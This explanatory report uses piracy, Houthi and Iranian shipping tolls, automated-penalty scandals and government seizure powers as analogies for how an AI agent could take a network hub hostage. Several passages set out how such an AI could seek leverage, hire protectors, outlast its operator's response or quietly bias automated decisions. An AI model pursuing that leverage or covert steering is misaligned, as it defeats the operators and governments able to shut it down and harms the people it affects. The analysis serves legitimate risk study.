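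In *Governing Kidnap for Ransom*, Shortland argues that insurers' most important task is to keep ransoms down, because high profits attract more kidnappers. Insurers failed to do this in Somalia, and Good Authority attributes the surge in piracy there to a few unusually large ransoms. In *Barrgh-gaining with Somali Pirates*, De Groot, Rablen and Shortland studied 179 hijackings and found that ransoms depended partly on what earlier owners had paid for similar ships. One impatient owner could therefore raise the ransom for the next.

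Ambrus and colleagues examined records of captives ransomed from the Barbary pirates of North Africa between 1575 and 1692. They found that delay lowered the ransom, largely because waiting signalled that the buyer would not pay much more. Somali pirates may have drawn the same conclusion from a shipowner who held out for months, which would help to explain why their negotiations took so long.

The pirates also had to keep order among themselves. Guards who mistreated the crew faced a $5,000 fine and dismissal, according to a UN document cited in *Pirate Trails*. Local shops supplied food and khat, a stimulant leaf, on credit. When the anthropologist Jatin Dua asked a shopkeeper how he knew pirates would pay him, he said they belonged to a *diya* group, like everyone else. A *diya* group is a set of related families who share responsibility for one another's debts and injuries. Dua explains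 in *Hijacked* (2019) that the shopkeeper could collect from the group if a pirate defaulted.

Above all, the pirates needed somewhere to keep a ship. Shortland and Varese (2012) show in *The Business of Pirate Protection* that clan elders and their militias, who were distinct from the pirates, protected the anchorages. The World Bank estimates that pirate commanders and their backers split 70% to 86% of the proceeds with local officials, elders, militias and businessmen. In the port of Xarardheere, the Islamist group al-Shabaab reportedly agreed to take 20% of each ransom.

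Most elders along the coast refused to host pirates. The Conversation's *Want to stop Somali piracy?* suggests that they refused because armed men frighten away trading boats and the pirates' money undermines the elders' authority.

The arrangement let pirates collect ransoms but did not win them political concessions. In April 2011 pirates accepted a ransom for the tanker *Asphalt Venture* but kept seven of its Indian crew, demanding that India free captured pirates. India refused, and the seven came home only in 2014.

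### Why the hijackings stopped and then resumed

Pirates hijacked 50 ships in 2010, 31 in 2011 and 15 in 2012. More than 40 countries had joined the naval operations against them, and many owners had put armed guards on board.

The reputation model predicts more cheating as a shutdown nears, but Somali pirates mostly raised their prices instead. According to an article on MarineLink, the pirates had more than 250 investors at the peak. Before 2010 these investors could count on a quick deal and another capture, but later they tried to get as much as possible from each ship because there might not be another. Cheating would also have gained the pirates little, because a ship they kept after payment still needed guards, food and an anchorage, whereas a ransomware group can keep a copy of stolen data for nothing.

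Nautilus' *How to Negotiate Like—or Against—a Pirate* reports that the pirates' total income stayed about the same as their successes declined. But in 2012 their income fell to about $36 million to $40 million, roughly a quarter of what they had made the year before.

The World Bank warned in 2013 that patrols and guards would work only while they stayed in place, and thought a lasting solution depended on the people ashore who made piracy possible. *Study pinpoints where and why only parts of Somalia protect the pirates*, from the University of Oxford, similarly found that local elites stopped supporting pirates when they had better economic alternatives.

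Somali piracy began to return in late 2023, when many warships had moved to the Red Sea. By mid-September 2026, the International Maritime Organization had recorded at least 15 attacks that year, and pirates held four commercial vessels (allAfrica, *Somali Pirates Release Hijacked Ship and Crew*, 2026). Security sources in Puntland, a region of northern Somalia, said $2.5 million had been paid for the cargo ship *Lutuf* (Geo News, *Somali pirates free hijacked vessel*, 2026). Puntland's maritime police reported freeing a tanker that pirates had held for over five months (The Maritime Executive, *Somali Forces Free Second Tanker Held by Pirates for Five Months*). Puntland and the federal government disagree about whether ransoms or military pressure freed the ships.

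### The Houthi campaign

The Houthis control Yemen's capital, Sanaa, and most of the populous north-west, though hardly any government recognises them. They have a long coastline, an army, and missiles and drones supplied largely by Iran. Ships approaching the Suez Canal from the south have to pass their coast on the way through the Bab el-Mandeb strait.

On 19 November 2023, during Israel's war in Gaza, Houthi fighters landed by helicopter on the *Galaxy Leader*, a car carrier linked to an Israeli businessman. They held its 25 crew members for 14 months and attacked more than 100 merchant ships over roughly the same period. The Houthis sank two ships in 2024 and two more within a few days in July 2025, and their attacks have killed at least nine sailors.

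Over 26,000 ships used the Suez Canal in 2023, but only about 13,200 did in 2024. Egypt's revenue from the canal dropped from about $10 billion to $4 billion. Most container lines went around Africa, which adds ten days or more and up to $1 million in fuel to a voyage between Asia and Europe. For ships that kept using the Red Sea, insurance against war damage rose from well under 0.1% of the ship's value to as much as 1%, or $1 million per voyage for a ship worth $100 million.

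Comparing the number of attacks with the number of ships using the canal suggests a risk of attack of less than 1% per passage, and most attacks did not sink or disable the ship. The shipping lines behaved much like the banks that drop a whole country to avoid a small chance of a ruinous penalty. But the estimate understates the danger to the ships that left, because many had links to Israel, the United States or Britain.

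Some container ships had returned by the end of 2025, but the conflict widened in 2026. In June, the EU's naval mission rated the risk as high for ships with Israeli or American links and low for all others (EUNAVFOR Aspides' *Informational Message to the Shipping Industry* (2026)). Global News' *Iran-backed Houthis say they will block Saudi shipping at Red Sea gateway* (2026) reported that the Houthis declared a maritime embargo on Saudi Arabia on 20 July in retaliation for a blockade. The EU mission raised its threat level within days (gCaptain's *Middle East Shipping Threats Rise as Owners Plot Best Course* (2026)).

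On 25 July the Houthis said they had struck Saudi oil installations. The next day only 11 commodity vessels passed through Bab el-Mandeb, the fewest in months, according to MarineLink's *Red Sea Shipping Slows After Houthi Attack on Saudi Arabia* (2026). Chinese-owned tankers carrying Saudi oil were among those still getting through.

By September the Houthis were fighting for the coast and had seized the port of Mocha. Oil traded above $100 a barrel while the Red Sea and the Strait of Hormuz remained heavily disrupted (MarineLink's *Houthi Advance Toward Bab el-Mandeb Raises New Shipping Threat* (2026)). By mid-November the front had barely moved, though the Houthis had retaken positions above the Bab el-Mandeb strait, according to The Maritime Executive's *Houthis Recapture Positions Overlooking the Bab el Mandeb* (2026).

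### An office for bans and permits

The Houthis wanted companies to stop serving Israel, so they had to tell shipowners which conduct they objected to and spare those who complied. A threat against every ship would have given owners no reason to change their behaviour. In 2024 the Houthis set up the Humanitarian Operations Coordination Center in Sanaa to deal with the shipping industry.

One of the office's early notices to insurers and shipping firms banned American and British ships, as well as ships wholly or partly owned by Israelis, The Jerusalem Post reported. In March 2025 the Houthis gave Israel four days to let aid into Gaza, then announced a new ban. This time the office targeted only ships that were wholly Israeli-owned or flew the Israeli flag (S&P Global's *Houthis renew threats on Israel in retaliation against Gaza blockade*).

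The Humanitarian Operations Coordination Center (HOCC) later announced "sanctions" on 64 companies whose ships had called at Israeli ports. It said it had warned them before the ships arrived, according to India Shipping News' *Humanitarian Operations Coordination Center imposes sanctions on 64 Companies*, which carried the Houthis' own account. A ban covered a company's vessels across the Red Sea, the Gulf of Aden and the Arabian Sea (Shipping Telegraph's *Yemen's HOCC send warnings to 64 shipowners for failing to avoid Israel*).

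The office also accepts clearance requests emailed at least two days before a ship enters Yemeni waters, and it promises a reply within 24 hours of receiving a complete application. It calls the service free and voluntary and cites the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, PortNews reports.

The procedure looks much like OFAC's, with definitions, penalties for a target's partners and a page of frequently asked questions. But the office never published the names of the 64 companies. Owners can search a database for their ships, though The Maritime Executive's *Houthis Publish a Safety FAQ for Red Sea Shipping* warns that the database may be wrong, that a search could draw attention to a ship, and that a clean result does not guarantee safety.

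Such errors give owners less reason to comply, since the Houthis might still attack a ship that had avoided Israeli ports.

An owner who contacts the office also takes a legal risk. Yemen's rival maritime authority, in Aden, told ships in August 2025 not to answer the Houthis' demands and warned that contact could breach sanctions, according to GAC's *Security advisory urges non-compliance with HOCC demands* (2025).

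### Did ships pay for passage?

In 2024 a UN panel of experts on Yemen passed on an estimate that the Houthis were earning about $180 million a month from safe-passage fees. The panel said it could not verify the estimate, and the Houthi office says it charges nothing.

About 1,100 ships a month used the Suez Canal that year. If all of them had paid, the average fee would have been over $160,000. A detour would have cost several times as much, so some owners plausibly paid. But to reach the estimated total, nearly every ship would have had to pay, including ships from countries friendly to the Houthis, or a smaller number would have had to pay far more. Many owners also had reason to fear American sanctions if they sent the Houthis money. The estimate is therefore weak evidence of a toll on the whole route, though it may reflect real payments by some owners.

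### What the Houthis gained politically

The Houthis' clearest success was a truce with the United States, brokered by Oman. The United States began an intensive bombing campaign against them in March 2025, and on 6 May President Trump announced that it would stop. In return, the Houthis agreed to stop attacking US-linked ships in the Red Sea and the Gulf of Aden.

Both governments could present this as a victory. The Houthis gave up attacking one group of ships, but they kept their weapons and control of their coast, and did not promise not to attack Israel. Two months later they sank the *Magic Seas* and the *Eternity C*. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Conflict-Driven Chokepoint Disruptions* (2026) concludes that two years of American and British airstrikes failed to stop Houthi operations, and that naval pressure does not work without pressure on land and on a group's patrons.

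The truce was a simple bargain in which each side could see whether the other had stopped shooting and could start again if it had not. It did not settle the wider dispute. US sanctions continued, and in September 2025 the Houthi office retaliated by announcing sanctions on 13 American companies, including ExxonMobil and Chevron (MCAC's *Yemen's Houthis say they will target US oil firms with sanctions*).

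The Houthis had much less success with Israel. Israel did not lift its block on aid when the Houthis' four-day ultimatum expired in March 2025. The Gaza ceasefires of January and October that year met part of what the Houthis wanted, but other parties negotiated both, and there is little evidence that the shipping attacks decided either.

### Iran and the Strait of Hormuz

Unlike the Houthis, Iran has recognised borders, embassies and a seat at the United Nations. After the American and Israeli attack in February 2026, it closed the Strait of Hormuz, which had carried about a fifth of the world's oil. The Council on Foreign Relations recounts that Washington tried every available economic tool within weeks, but none could create another export route. In late July fewer than ten commodity vessels a day were passing through the strait.

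Iran's legal right to exploit its position on the Strait of Hormuz is much less clear than its ability to do so. At its narrowest, the strait lies entirely within the territorial waters of Iran and Oman, but the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea gives foreign ships a right of passage through such straits that coastal states may not suspend. Iran signed the convention but never ratified it, and argues that the full right belongs only to countries that have ratified it. The United States has not ratified it either.

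The convention also forbids a coastal state from charging ships merely for passing through its territorial sea, though the state may charge for specific services. This probably explains why Iran said in June that it would seek "service fees" for keeping ships safe, rather than tolls (Egypt Independent's *Iran says it's looking to impose service fees, not tolls* (2026)). An Iranian official later cited Iran's territorial waters as the basis for the fees, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Despite Trump's denial, Iran says it plans to charge ships*. *No tolls, just fees?* (Stephen N R, 2026) describes the legal debate that followed. Dua notes that rulers around the Indian Ocean charged merchants for protection centuries ago, and that some later had to deny European accusations of piracy.

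Most evidence of actual payment comes from Iran. In June, Press TV's *Ships paying up to $2 million under new maritime services plan* (2026) reported fees of $1.5 million to $2 million, with some ships paying in goods, services or cryptocurrency. Press TV is a state broadcaster with an interest in making the scheme look accepted. In July, an Iranian ambassador promised discounts to countries that had supported Tehran (Israel National News' *Tehran asserts Hormuz transit fees while offering breaks to 'friendly' states* (2026)). Iran did not announce until late August that ships from "authorised" countries would have to pay (Webindia123's *Iran approves service fees for "authorised" ships transiting Strait of Hormuz* (2026)). Any earlier payments may therefore have been individual arrangements.

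A $2 million fee on a tanker carrying two million barrels comes to $1 a barrel, a small sum when oil costs $100, so the fee alone is unlikely to have kept most ships away. They also faced the danger of attack, possible sanctions and an American blockade of ships going to or from Iranian ports. The US Navy runs its own permit system there and, according to a notice from the naval information centre JMIC (2026), lets humanitarian cargoes through after vetting.

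Even if ten ships a day had each paid $2 million, Iran would have earned $20 million a day. Exporting 1.5 million barrels of oil a day, roughly its prewar level, would have earned it $150 million a day at $100 a barrel. The closure imposed enormous costs on other countries and gave Iran something to offer them, but the United States was still adding sanctions in December.

### What an actor without territory or fighters would lack

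Seizing a ship was the cheap part of Somali piracy, with a typical expedition costing about $30,000. Holding the ship for eight months required militias to guard it and a coast where nobody would retake it. An AI agent with access to a payment hub similarly has the means to seize a valuable position, but it runs on machines that belong to its operator, so it has no secure base from which to hold that position.

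The Houthis and Iran could repeat their threats because their enemies could not easily remove them. The Houthis kept their missiles through seven weeks of intensive American bombing and then got a truce. An AI agent would likewise have to survive its operator's first response before it could bargain by offering to stop.

An AI with a hub's records might be much better than the Houthis at administration. The Houthis' office promises an answer within a day and keeps a database that shipowners cannot trust, while the AI could check ownership in seconds and spare every customer that complied. Its demands would be clearer and its promises more precise, but the hub's operator could still restore service.

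An AI could try to hire protection, as the pirates did. It would need money that nobody could freeze and people willing to defend its access against the operator and the police. Judging by how Somali ransoms were shared, these protectors would want most of the proceeds. They could also change sides, as some Somali elites did when lawful trade paid better.

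## Audits and court rulings on automated penalties without human review

Governments and online platforms have used computer programs to demand money, seize tax refunds and redirect income without anybody checking each decision. A program inside a benefits office does not need the protection that Somali pirates had to buy from elders and militias, because the people who receive its letters assume that the letters carry the government's authority.

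### From a data match to a penalty

An automated penalty usually starts when a program compares two sets of records, such as the wages a person reported to a benefits office and the wages on file at the tax office. The program applies a rule or a score to any difference and, if the result crosses a threshold, sends a demand or blocks a payment. The person can appeal, but often only after the penalty has begun, and then has to prove the program wrong.

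A program that issues penalties has no legal power of its own. Most people would ignore a stranger's letter demanding $2,000 for undeclared wages, but the same letter from a benefits office works because the office can deduct the money from future payments, and banks and employers obey its orders. A program has borrowed authority when people obey its output because they attribute that output to the institution running the program.

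The institution can also deny that an automated output was its decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), an Australian taxpayer had paid a lump sum after receiving a computer-generated letter stating that the sum included interest. The tax office later demanded more interest. A federal appeals court sided with the office by two votes to one, because no official had decided to waive the interest.

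### Robodebt

In *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)*, the federal judge Beach (2026) describes Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019. The program took a person's income from tax records, spread it evenly across the fortnights of the period, and compared the result with what the person had reported to the benefits office. It then asked the person to explain any gap. If the person didn't provide enough information, the government recorded a debt, which it could recover from future benefits, tax refunds or bank accounts.

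Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefits for the other half, correctly reporting no income. The tax office records A$13,000, which averages A$500 a fortnight over the whole year. If benefits fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$150 a fortnight, the program calculates an overpayment of A$175 a fortnight, or A$2,275 over 13 fortnights. The student owes nothing, but may have to find old payslips to prove it.

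In the weeks before Christmas 2016, the government sent more than 20,000 notices a week, according to LSJ, an Australian law journal. In total it unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people. It collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, an average of nearly A$2,000 each.

The government had plenty of warning. An administrative tribunal repeatedly rejected income averaging as proof of a debt, and government lawyers had advised that it was unlawful. A summary of the report by the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, a public inquiry, describes heavy public criticism by the end of 2016, but the scheme continued for almost three more years.

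The government had refunded A$707.9 million by June 2021, when a court approved a further A$112 million to settle a class action. The Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) found little evidence that ministers or senior officials had known the scheme was unlawful, and suggested that a "stuff-up" was more likely than a conspiracy. The royal commission reported two years later, and its evidence led the claimants to add a claim of misfeasance in public office, which covers officials who knowingly or recklessly exceed their powers.

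In June 2026 Beach approved a new settlement that includes A$475 million in compensation for about 125,000 registered claimants. SBS News's *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government at more than A$2.4 billion. That figure appears to include the A$1.763 billion in cancelled debts, more than half of which the government had never collected.

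### Michigan's unemployment fraud system

Michigan went further than Robodebt by using its MiDAS system to accuse people of fraud. From October 2013, the system checked unemployment claims, some up to six years old, for discrepancies. It sent claimants a questionnaire, often through an online account they no longer checked, and could treat a missing answer as evidence of fraud. The state then added large fines and seized wages and tax refunds.

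Michigan later admitted that nobody had double-checked the computer's conclusions, according to Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused*. By the time of an earlier settlement over the system, the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings were false. University of Michigan (2024) gives a later figure of about 40,000 people wrongly accused.

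The best-known statistic, reported in InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*, is that 93% of the MiDAS fraud accusations that no human had reviewed were wrong. Separately, the state auditor found that only 8% of appealed fraud findings survived. People who appeal are more likely to be innocent, but the two results are close enough to suggest that the system was nearly always wrong when it operated without human review.

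The auditor found that the agency had failed to give proper notice of accusations in 2014, so some of the accused could not appeal in time, according to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017).

The automatic findings stopped in August 2015, and claimants sued the state of Michigan that year. The state's supreme court later allowed them to seek damages for a violation of their constitutional rights, and in October 2022 the state agreed to pay $20 million. A judge gave final approval to the settlement 15 months later. According to the AI Incident Database, only people whose assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015 could claim a share.

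### YouTube's Content ID

YouTube's Content ID system scans uploads for copyrighted music and video by comparing them with reference files from film studios, record labels and other approved rights holders. When it finds a match, it applies the policy the rights holder chose in advance, which may be to block the video, track its audience or take its advertising revenue.

YouTube's Content ID system made 2,502,941,368 copyright claims in 2025, according to TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.5 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2025*, citing YouTube's latest transparency report. Only 4,454 rights holders used Content ID, and they chose to take the revenue in over 90% of cases. By the end of 2024, the system had brought rights holders more than $12 billion.

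Uploaders disputed 12.8 million of the 2025 claims, or 0.51%, and won 67% of those disputes. A dispute goes first to the claimant, who can release the claim or uphold it. YouTube's *Access for all, a balanced ecosystem, and powerful tools* explains that if the claimant does not reply within 30 days, the claim expires and YouTube counts this as a win for the uploader. Some of these wins may therefore reflect a claimant's lack of interest. Uploaders who appealed after losing a dispute won 75% of the time. 10,698 claims reached the last stage, where the rights holder has to sue to keep the video down, and fewer than 1% of those led to a lawsuit.

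If every undisputed claim were correct, the error rate would be at most about 0.5%. But many uploaders may not know their rights, or may not think a few dollars of advertising revenue is worth an argument. Bechtold, Arnorsson and Peukert, in *Out of Tune?*, avoided this problem by uploading several thousand videos themselves, in private mode. Content ID claimed 45% of the videos it should have left alone and missed 45% of those it should have claimed. The false-claim rate covers only music that nobody was entitled to claim, which may be a small part of what people upload. The researchers attribute the false claims largely to copyright trolls, people who claim rights to collect money from others.

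Manual copyright claims are not obviously more reliable than automated ones. TorrentFreak's *YouTube Processed 2.2 Billion Content ID Copyright Claims in 2024* reports that uploaders disputed 1.13% of manual claims in 2024 and 0.54% of automated ones.

YouTube also accepts removal requests, which, unlike most Content ID claims, can put a strike on the uploader's channel. In October 2026 a company called Media Nov Records used an automated tool to claim the musician Samantha Shokin's recording of a 19th-century Bulgarian folk song. YouTube removed the video, gave her channel a strike and rejected both her appeals, according to Novaknown's *YouTube Pulled a Musician's Song on an AI Content Mill's Automated Claim* (2026). The company ignored Shokin but dropped its claim within minutes of a reporter's email.

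### False matches in sanctions screening

Banks compare the names of customers and payees with sanctions lists. They use "fuzzy" matching, which scores how similar two names are, because exact matching would miss variant spellings and names that sanctioned people may have altered.

Most alerts from sanctions screening are false, often more than 90%. Suppose a bank screens a million customers, ten of whom are on a sanctions list. A program that catches nine of the ten and wrongly flags one in a thousand of the others will produce about 1,009 alerts, of which about 1,000 are false. The program is accurate by most standards, but most of its alerts are false because so few customers are sanctioned.

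Better software can reduce the problem. In *Can LLMs Improve Sanctions Screening in the Financial System?*, Allen and Hatfield (2025) tested language models at the Federal Reserve on names and addresses. On average, the models produced 92% fewer false positives and detected 11% more true matches than the best fuzzy-matching program. In the example above, a 92% reduction would still leave about 80 innocent customers under suspicion.

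A false alert does less harm if a compliance officer checks it before the bank acts, but it may reach someone who has neither the time nor the information to check it. In 2011 a California car dealer refused to sell a car to Sergio Ramirez because TransUnion, a credit agency, had put an alert on his credit report about a possible match with OFAC's sanctions list. TransUnion had compared only first and last names. In a class action on behalf of 8,185 people with similar alerts, a jury awarded more than $60 million. In 2021 the US Supreme Court ruled that only the 1,853 people whose reports had gone to other businesses could claim damages over the alerts.

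A mistaken line in a credit report was enough to stop the sale to Ramirez because the dealer was afraid of breaking OFAC's rules. Neither TransUnion nor its software could impose sanctions on him.

### Legal limits on decisions without a person

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation allows fully automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects on a person only if a contract requires them, a law authorises them or the person has explicitly agreed. When a company relies on a contract or consent, the person can give their side, contest the decision and ask for a human to intervene.

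This left an apparent loophole, in which one company calculated a score and another took the formal decision. In Germany, a woman who had been refused a loan asked the credit agency SCHUFA how it had scored her. SCHUFA gave only a general explanation and argued that the lenders made the decisions. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating the score can itself be an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges reasoned that otherwise only the lender would have to explain the score, which the agency understood but the lender might not.

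The court went further in February 2025, in a case about an Austrian customer whom a mobile phone company had refused a €10-a-month contract. It held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the program had used her data, and that a copy of a complex formula would not be enough. If a company claims that the explanation would reveal trade secrets, a regulator or court has to weigh the competing interests.

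Britain has since loosened its version of the rule. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 permits most significant automated decisions if the organisation tells people about them and offers human review. It sets stricter limits for decisions that use sensitive data. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a smaller change that would let a company rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision.

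In Australia, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended a clear route to review, plain explanations, published rules and a body to audit automated decisions. After the commission reported, Community Legal Centres Australia complained in *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* that debt letters still gave little reason for a debt. BTW Media reports that a government update in March 2026 still listed some of the recommended work as under way.

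All these rules depend on what counts as human involvement. An employee who approves hundreds of results an hour is unlikely to catch many errors, even if the employer calls this review.

### Steering outcomes without making a demand

An AI system inside such a process could affect many people without any authority of its own. If it added a million false claims to Content ID's 2.5 billion, and uploaders disputed them at the usual rate, there would be about 5,100 extra disputes among nearly 13 million. YouTube's published totals would hardly change. An AI that scored loan applicants or benefit claims could also favour some people over others, and the staff who acted on its scores might never notice a pattern.

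Robodebt and MiDAS are only indirect evidence for this danger, because officials chose the rules and the software had no aims that differed from theirs. The cases do show that many people will pay wrongful demands, or fail to challenge them, when the demands seem to come from a government.

This kind of influence is not leverage, because someone who receives an ordinary-looking debt notice doesn't know that it is being used to get something other than payment. To bargain, the system would have to reveal that it controlled the outcome, and the target could then report it.

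In 2019, Christopher Brady of Nebraska filed false copyright complaints against YouTube creators who made videos about the game Minecraft, and tried to use the complaints as leverage. One creator received a demand for $150 through PayPal or $75 in bitcoin. The threat was serious because three copyright strikes can close a channel. After the creators went public, YouTube restored their videos and sued Brady, who agreed to pay $25,000 and apologise.

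This kind of extortion works better when the official appeal process works badly. Suppose a channel is worth $10,000 to its owner, and an extortionist keeps his word 70% of the time after being paid. If half of appeals fail, the owner would pay up to $3,500 to avoid relying on one. If only one in ten fails, the owner would pay at most $700. Shokin lost two appeals without reaching anybody at either company, so a demand for money might have tempted her.

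A false claim can also make money without bargaining. Two men in Arizona collected about $23 million through Content ID by falsely claiming the rights to other people's songs. Their scheme ran for more than four years before US prosecutors charged them in 2021, and both pleaded guilty. An AI could copy the method, but it would need an account to receive the money, and the payments would leave a trail.

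### How long reversal took

| Case | How long the penalties lasted | What ended them | Redress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Over four years | The government stopped relying on averaging alone | Most refunds by June 2021; further compensation approved in June 2026 |
| MiDAS | 23 months | Michigan ended automatic fraud findings | Settlement final in January 2024 |
| Disputed Content ID claim | Up to 30 days after the dispute, if the claimant does not reply | The claim expires | Uploader regains control of the revenue |
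| Shokin's video | Less than seven weeks | A reporter's email to the claimant | Video restored |

An institution can switch off a program in a day if it wants to. YouTube had little to gain from keeping Shokin's video offline, and the claimant gave up as soon as a reporter took an interest. Robodebt was a budget measure meant to save money, and the government kept it going long after its flaws were public. An operator might be similarly reluctant to switch off an AI whose hidden choices happened to save the operator money, but it would not have that reason to tolerate a demand the AI made for itself.

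## How governments have used powers to seize, shut down or direct operators

A company that profits from an AI system may be slow to switch it off, but the company also has to obey its government. Many governments can order a company to stop a service, keep one running or let somebody else run it. An AI trying to keep its position at a network hub would therefore have to prevent both the operator and the government from removing it.

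### The main powers and their triggers

The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the US president direct private industry for national defence, which Congress has expanded to cover disasters and critical infrastructure. Its main power is to put government orders ahead of a company's other business. In January 2001 Presidents Clinton and Bush used it to make gas suppliers keep selling to a California utility close to bankruptcy. The act is better suited to getting more of what a company already sells than to getting something different. Under Commerce Department rules, a company may refuse a priority order if it doesn't supply the item or if the buyer won't accept its usual terms of sale.

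Section 706 of the Communications Act lets the president close radio stations, or have a government department run them, in a war, a disaster or another national emergency. The president can do the same to wired networks only after proclaiming a war or the threat of one. In both cases the government owes compensation for using the equipment. Congress wrote these provisions long before the commercial internet existed, and lawyers disagree about how much of it they cover.

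The US government can impose export controls without an emergency. The Commerce Department can write to a single company and require it to get a licence before it exports a particular product. Giving a foreigner access to controlled technology can count as an export even if the foreigner is in the United States.

European governments have similar powers, some of them very recent.

| Law | Trigger | What it allows |
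|---|---|---|
| UK Civil Contingencies Act 2004 | An emergency that threatens serious damage and that existing law may not handle in time | Temporary regulations, including taking property; they lapse within 30 days |
| UK Communications Act 2003 | A threat to public safety, public health or national security | Suspending or restricting a telecoms provider |
| UK Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act 2025 | Steelmaking equipment in England that is out of use or may soon be | Giving the company orders, or entering the site and running the equipment |
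| Dutch Goods Availability Act 1952 | A need to secure essential goods for an emergency | Orders to companies about those goods |
| EU AI Act 2024 | A breach of the act, or a serious risk from a general-purpose AI model | Requiring the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model |

The European Commission has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It can demand access to a model to evaluate it and fine a developer that ignores its demands up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. But withdrawing a model from the European market would not stop it from running elsewhere.

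### The steel seizure of 1952

In April 1952, during the Korean War, American steelworkers were about to strike, so President Truman ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. Daily work changed little, because Sawyer told the companies' presidents to keep running the mills for the government.

The companies sued, and in June the Supreme Court ruled against Truman by six votes to three in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. Justice Black's majority opinion held that a president can seize private property only with authority from Congress or the Constitution. Two statutes allowed seizures, but the government admitted it had not met their conditions. Five years earlier, Congress had rejected a general power to seize plants in labour disputes. The mills went back to their owners, and the workers went on strike for 53 days.

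The ruling restricts a president who acts alone, but a legislature can authorize a seizure. The ruling came after the government had held the mills for nearly eight weeks, so an operator may win in court and still have spent the whole emergency under government control.

### British Steel

By 2025 British Steel's works at Scunthorpe had the last two working blast furnaces in Britain. The Chinese company Jingye had owned British Steel since 2020 and said it was losing about £700,000 a day. Ministers said Jingye had stopped buying enough raw materials to keep the furnaces going. Cooling down can ruin a blast furnace, so the government had little time to act.

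The UK Parliament passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act in a single day, Saturday, 12 April 2025. The act left Jingye as the owner of British Steel, but it lets a minister give a steel company orders and send officials in, by force if necessary, to run its equipment. Anyone who disobeys without a reasonable excuse can go to prison for up to two years.

The government kept the furnaces running by finding coal and iron ore for them, and it spent more than £200 million on the company in the first six months. The takeover was fast, but it is only limited evidence that a state can always remove an operator, because the conditions were favourable. The furnaces stood in England, the materials were for sale on the world market, and the staff knew how to run the plant and wanted to keep their jobs. If the staff had left with Jingye's managers, the minister would have had authority over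 the furnaces but no civil servants who could operate them.

### Nexperia

Nexperia makes simple, cheap chips that carmakers use in huge numbers. It is based in the Dutch city of Nijmegen and owned by the Chinese company Wingtech. On 30 September 2025 the Dutch economy minister, Vincent Karremans, used the Goods Availability Act to take a one-year veto over the company's major decisions. He feared that its chief executive, Wingtech's founder Zhang Xuezheng, was moving technology and production out of Europe. A week later, in a separate case, an Amsterdam court that had already suspended Zhang put nearly all of Nexperia's shares under a custodian's control.

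The Netherlands now had legal control of the head office. But about 70% of the chips that Nexperia made in Europe went to China for packaging, the final step before sale. On 4 October China banned Nexperia's Chinese business from exporting finished chips. Honda stopped work at a factory in Mexico, and other carmakers warned of shortages. The Chinese business told its staff to ignore instructions from the head office in Nijmegen, and the head office stopped sending the Chinese business silicon wafers to package.

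China began exempting some exports in November, after a summit between Trump and Xi, and on 19 November Karremans suspended his order. The court's measures stayed in place, and in February 2026 the court ordered an investigation into the company's management. The two halves of Nexperia continued to fight over supplies.

The Dutch order was lawful and the company's head office obeyed it, but the Dutch government controlled only part of the production line. China could stop the rest because the packaging plant was on its territory. The case supports the view that a single state has weak authority over a hub that spans several countries, but the limit on Dutch power came from another state. Zhang, who had run the whole company, lost his post and did not regain it when Karremans backed down.

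### The order that took two AI models offline

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter saying it now needed a licence to export or transfer Mythos and Fable, the company's most advanced AI models (Mayer Brown, *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models*, 2026). The rule covered access by any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's own foreign employees.

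Anthropic disabled both models for all users that day, according to The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* (2026). *Sovereign by necessity?* explains that the company could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, and that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning or any remedy under their contracts. Anthropic's other models stayed available.

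Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the government had not published the order, so the public account of its reasons came mostly from Anthropic. The company believed officials were worried about a way to bypass the safeguards that limit Fable's use for tasks such as finding software vulnerabilities. According to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5*, Anthropic called the problem narrow and said it had received no detailed written evidence.

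Anthropic complied before raising its objections. In a statement carried by 860 AM The Answer's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline*, it accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but said it should do so through a fair and transparent process set out in law.

The Commerce Department later allowed release to certain trusted partners, then ended the restrictions on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. Both models were available again on 1 July. Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) reported that it was not clear what changes or assurances had persuaded officials. The public record doesn't show whether Anthropic changed its safeguards to get the restrictions lifted. If it did, the order gave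 the government leverage over the company as well as shutting down the models.

This is the best evidence so far that a state can remove a leading AI model quickly. Officials didn't need access to Anthropic's servers because the company's staff removed the models, which ran on computers that Anthropic could control. A letter to the developer would have achieved much less if thousands of people had already downloaded the models.

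### Anthropic and the Defense Department

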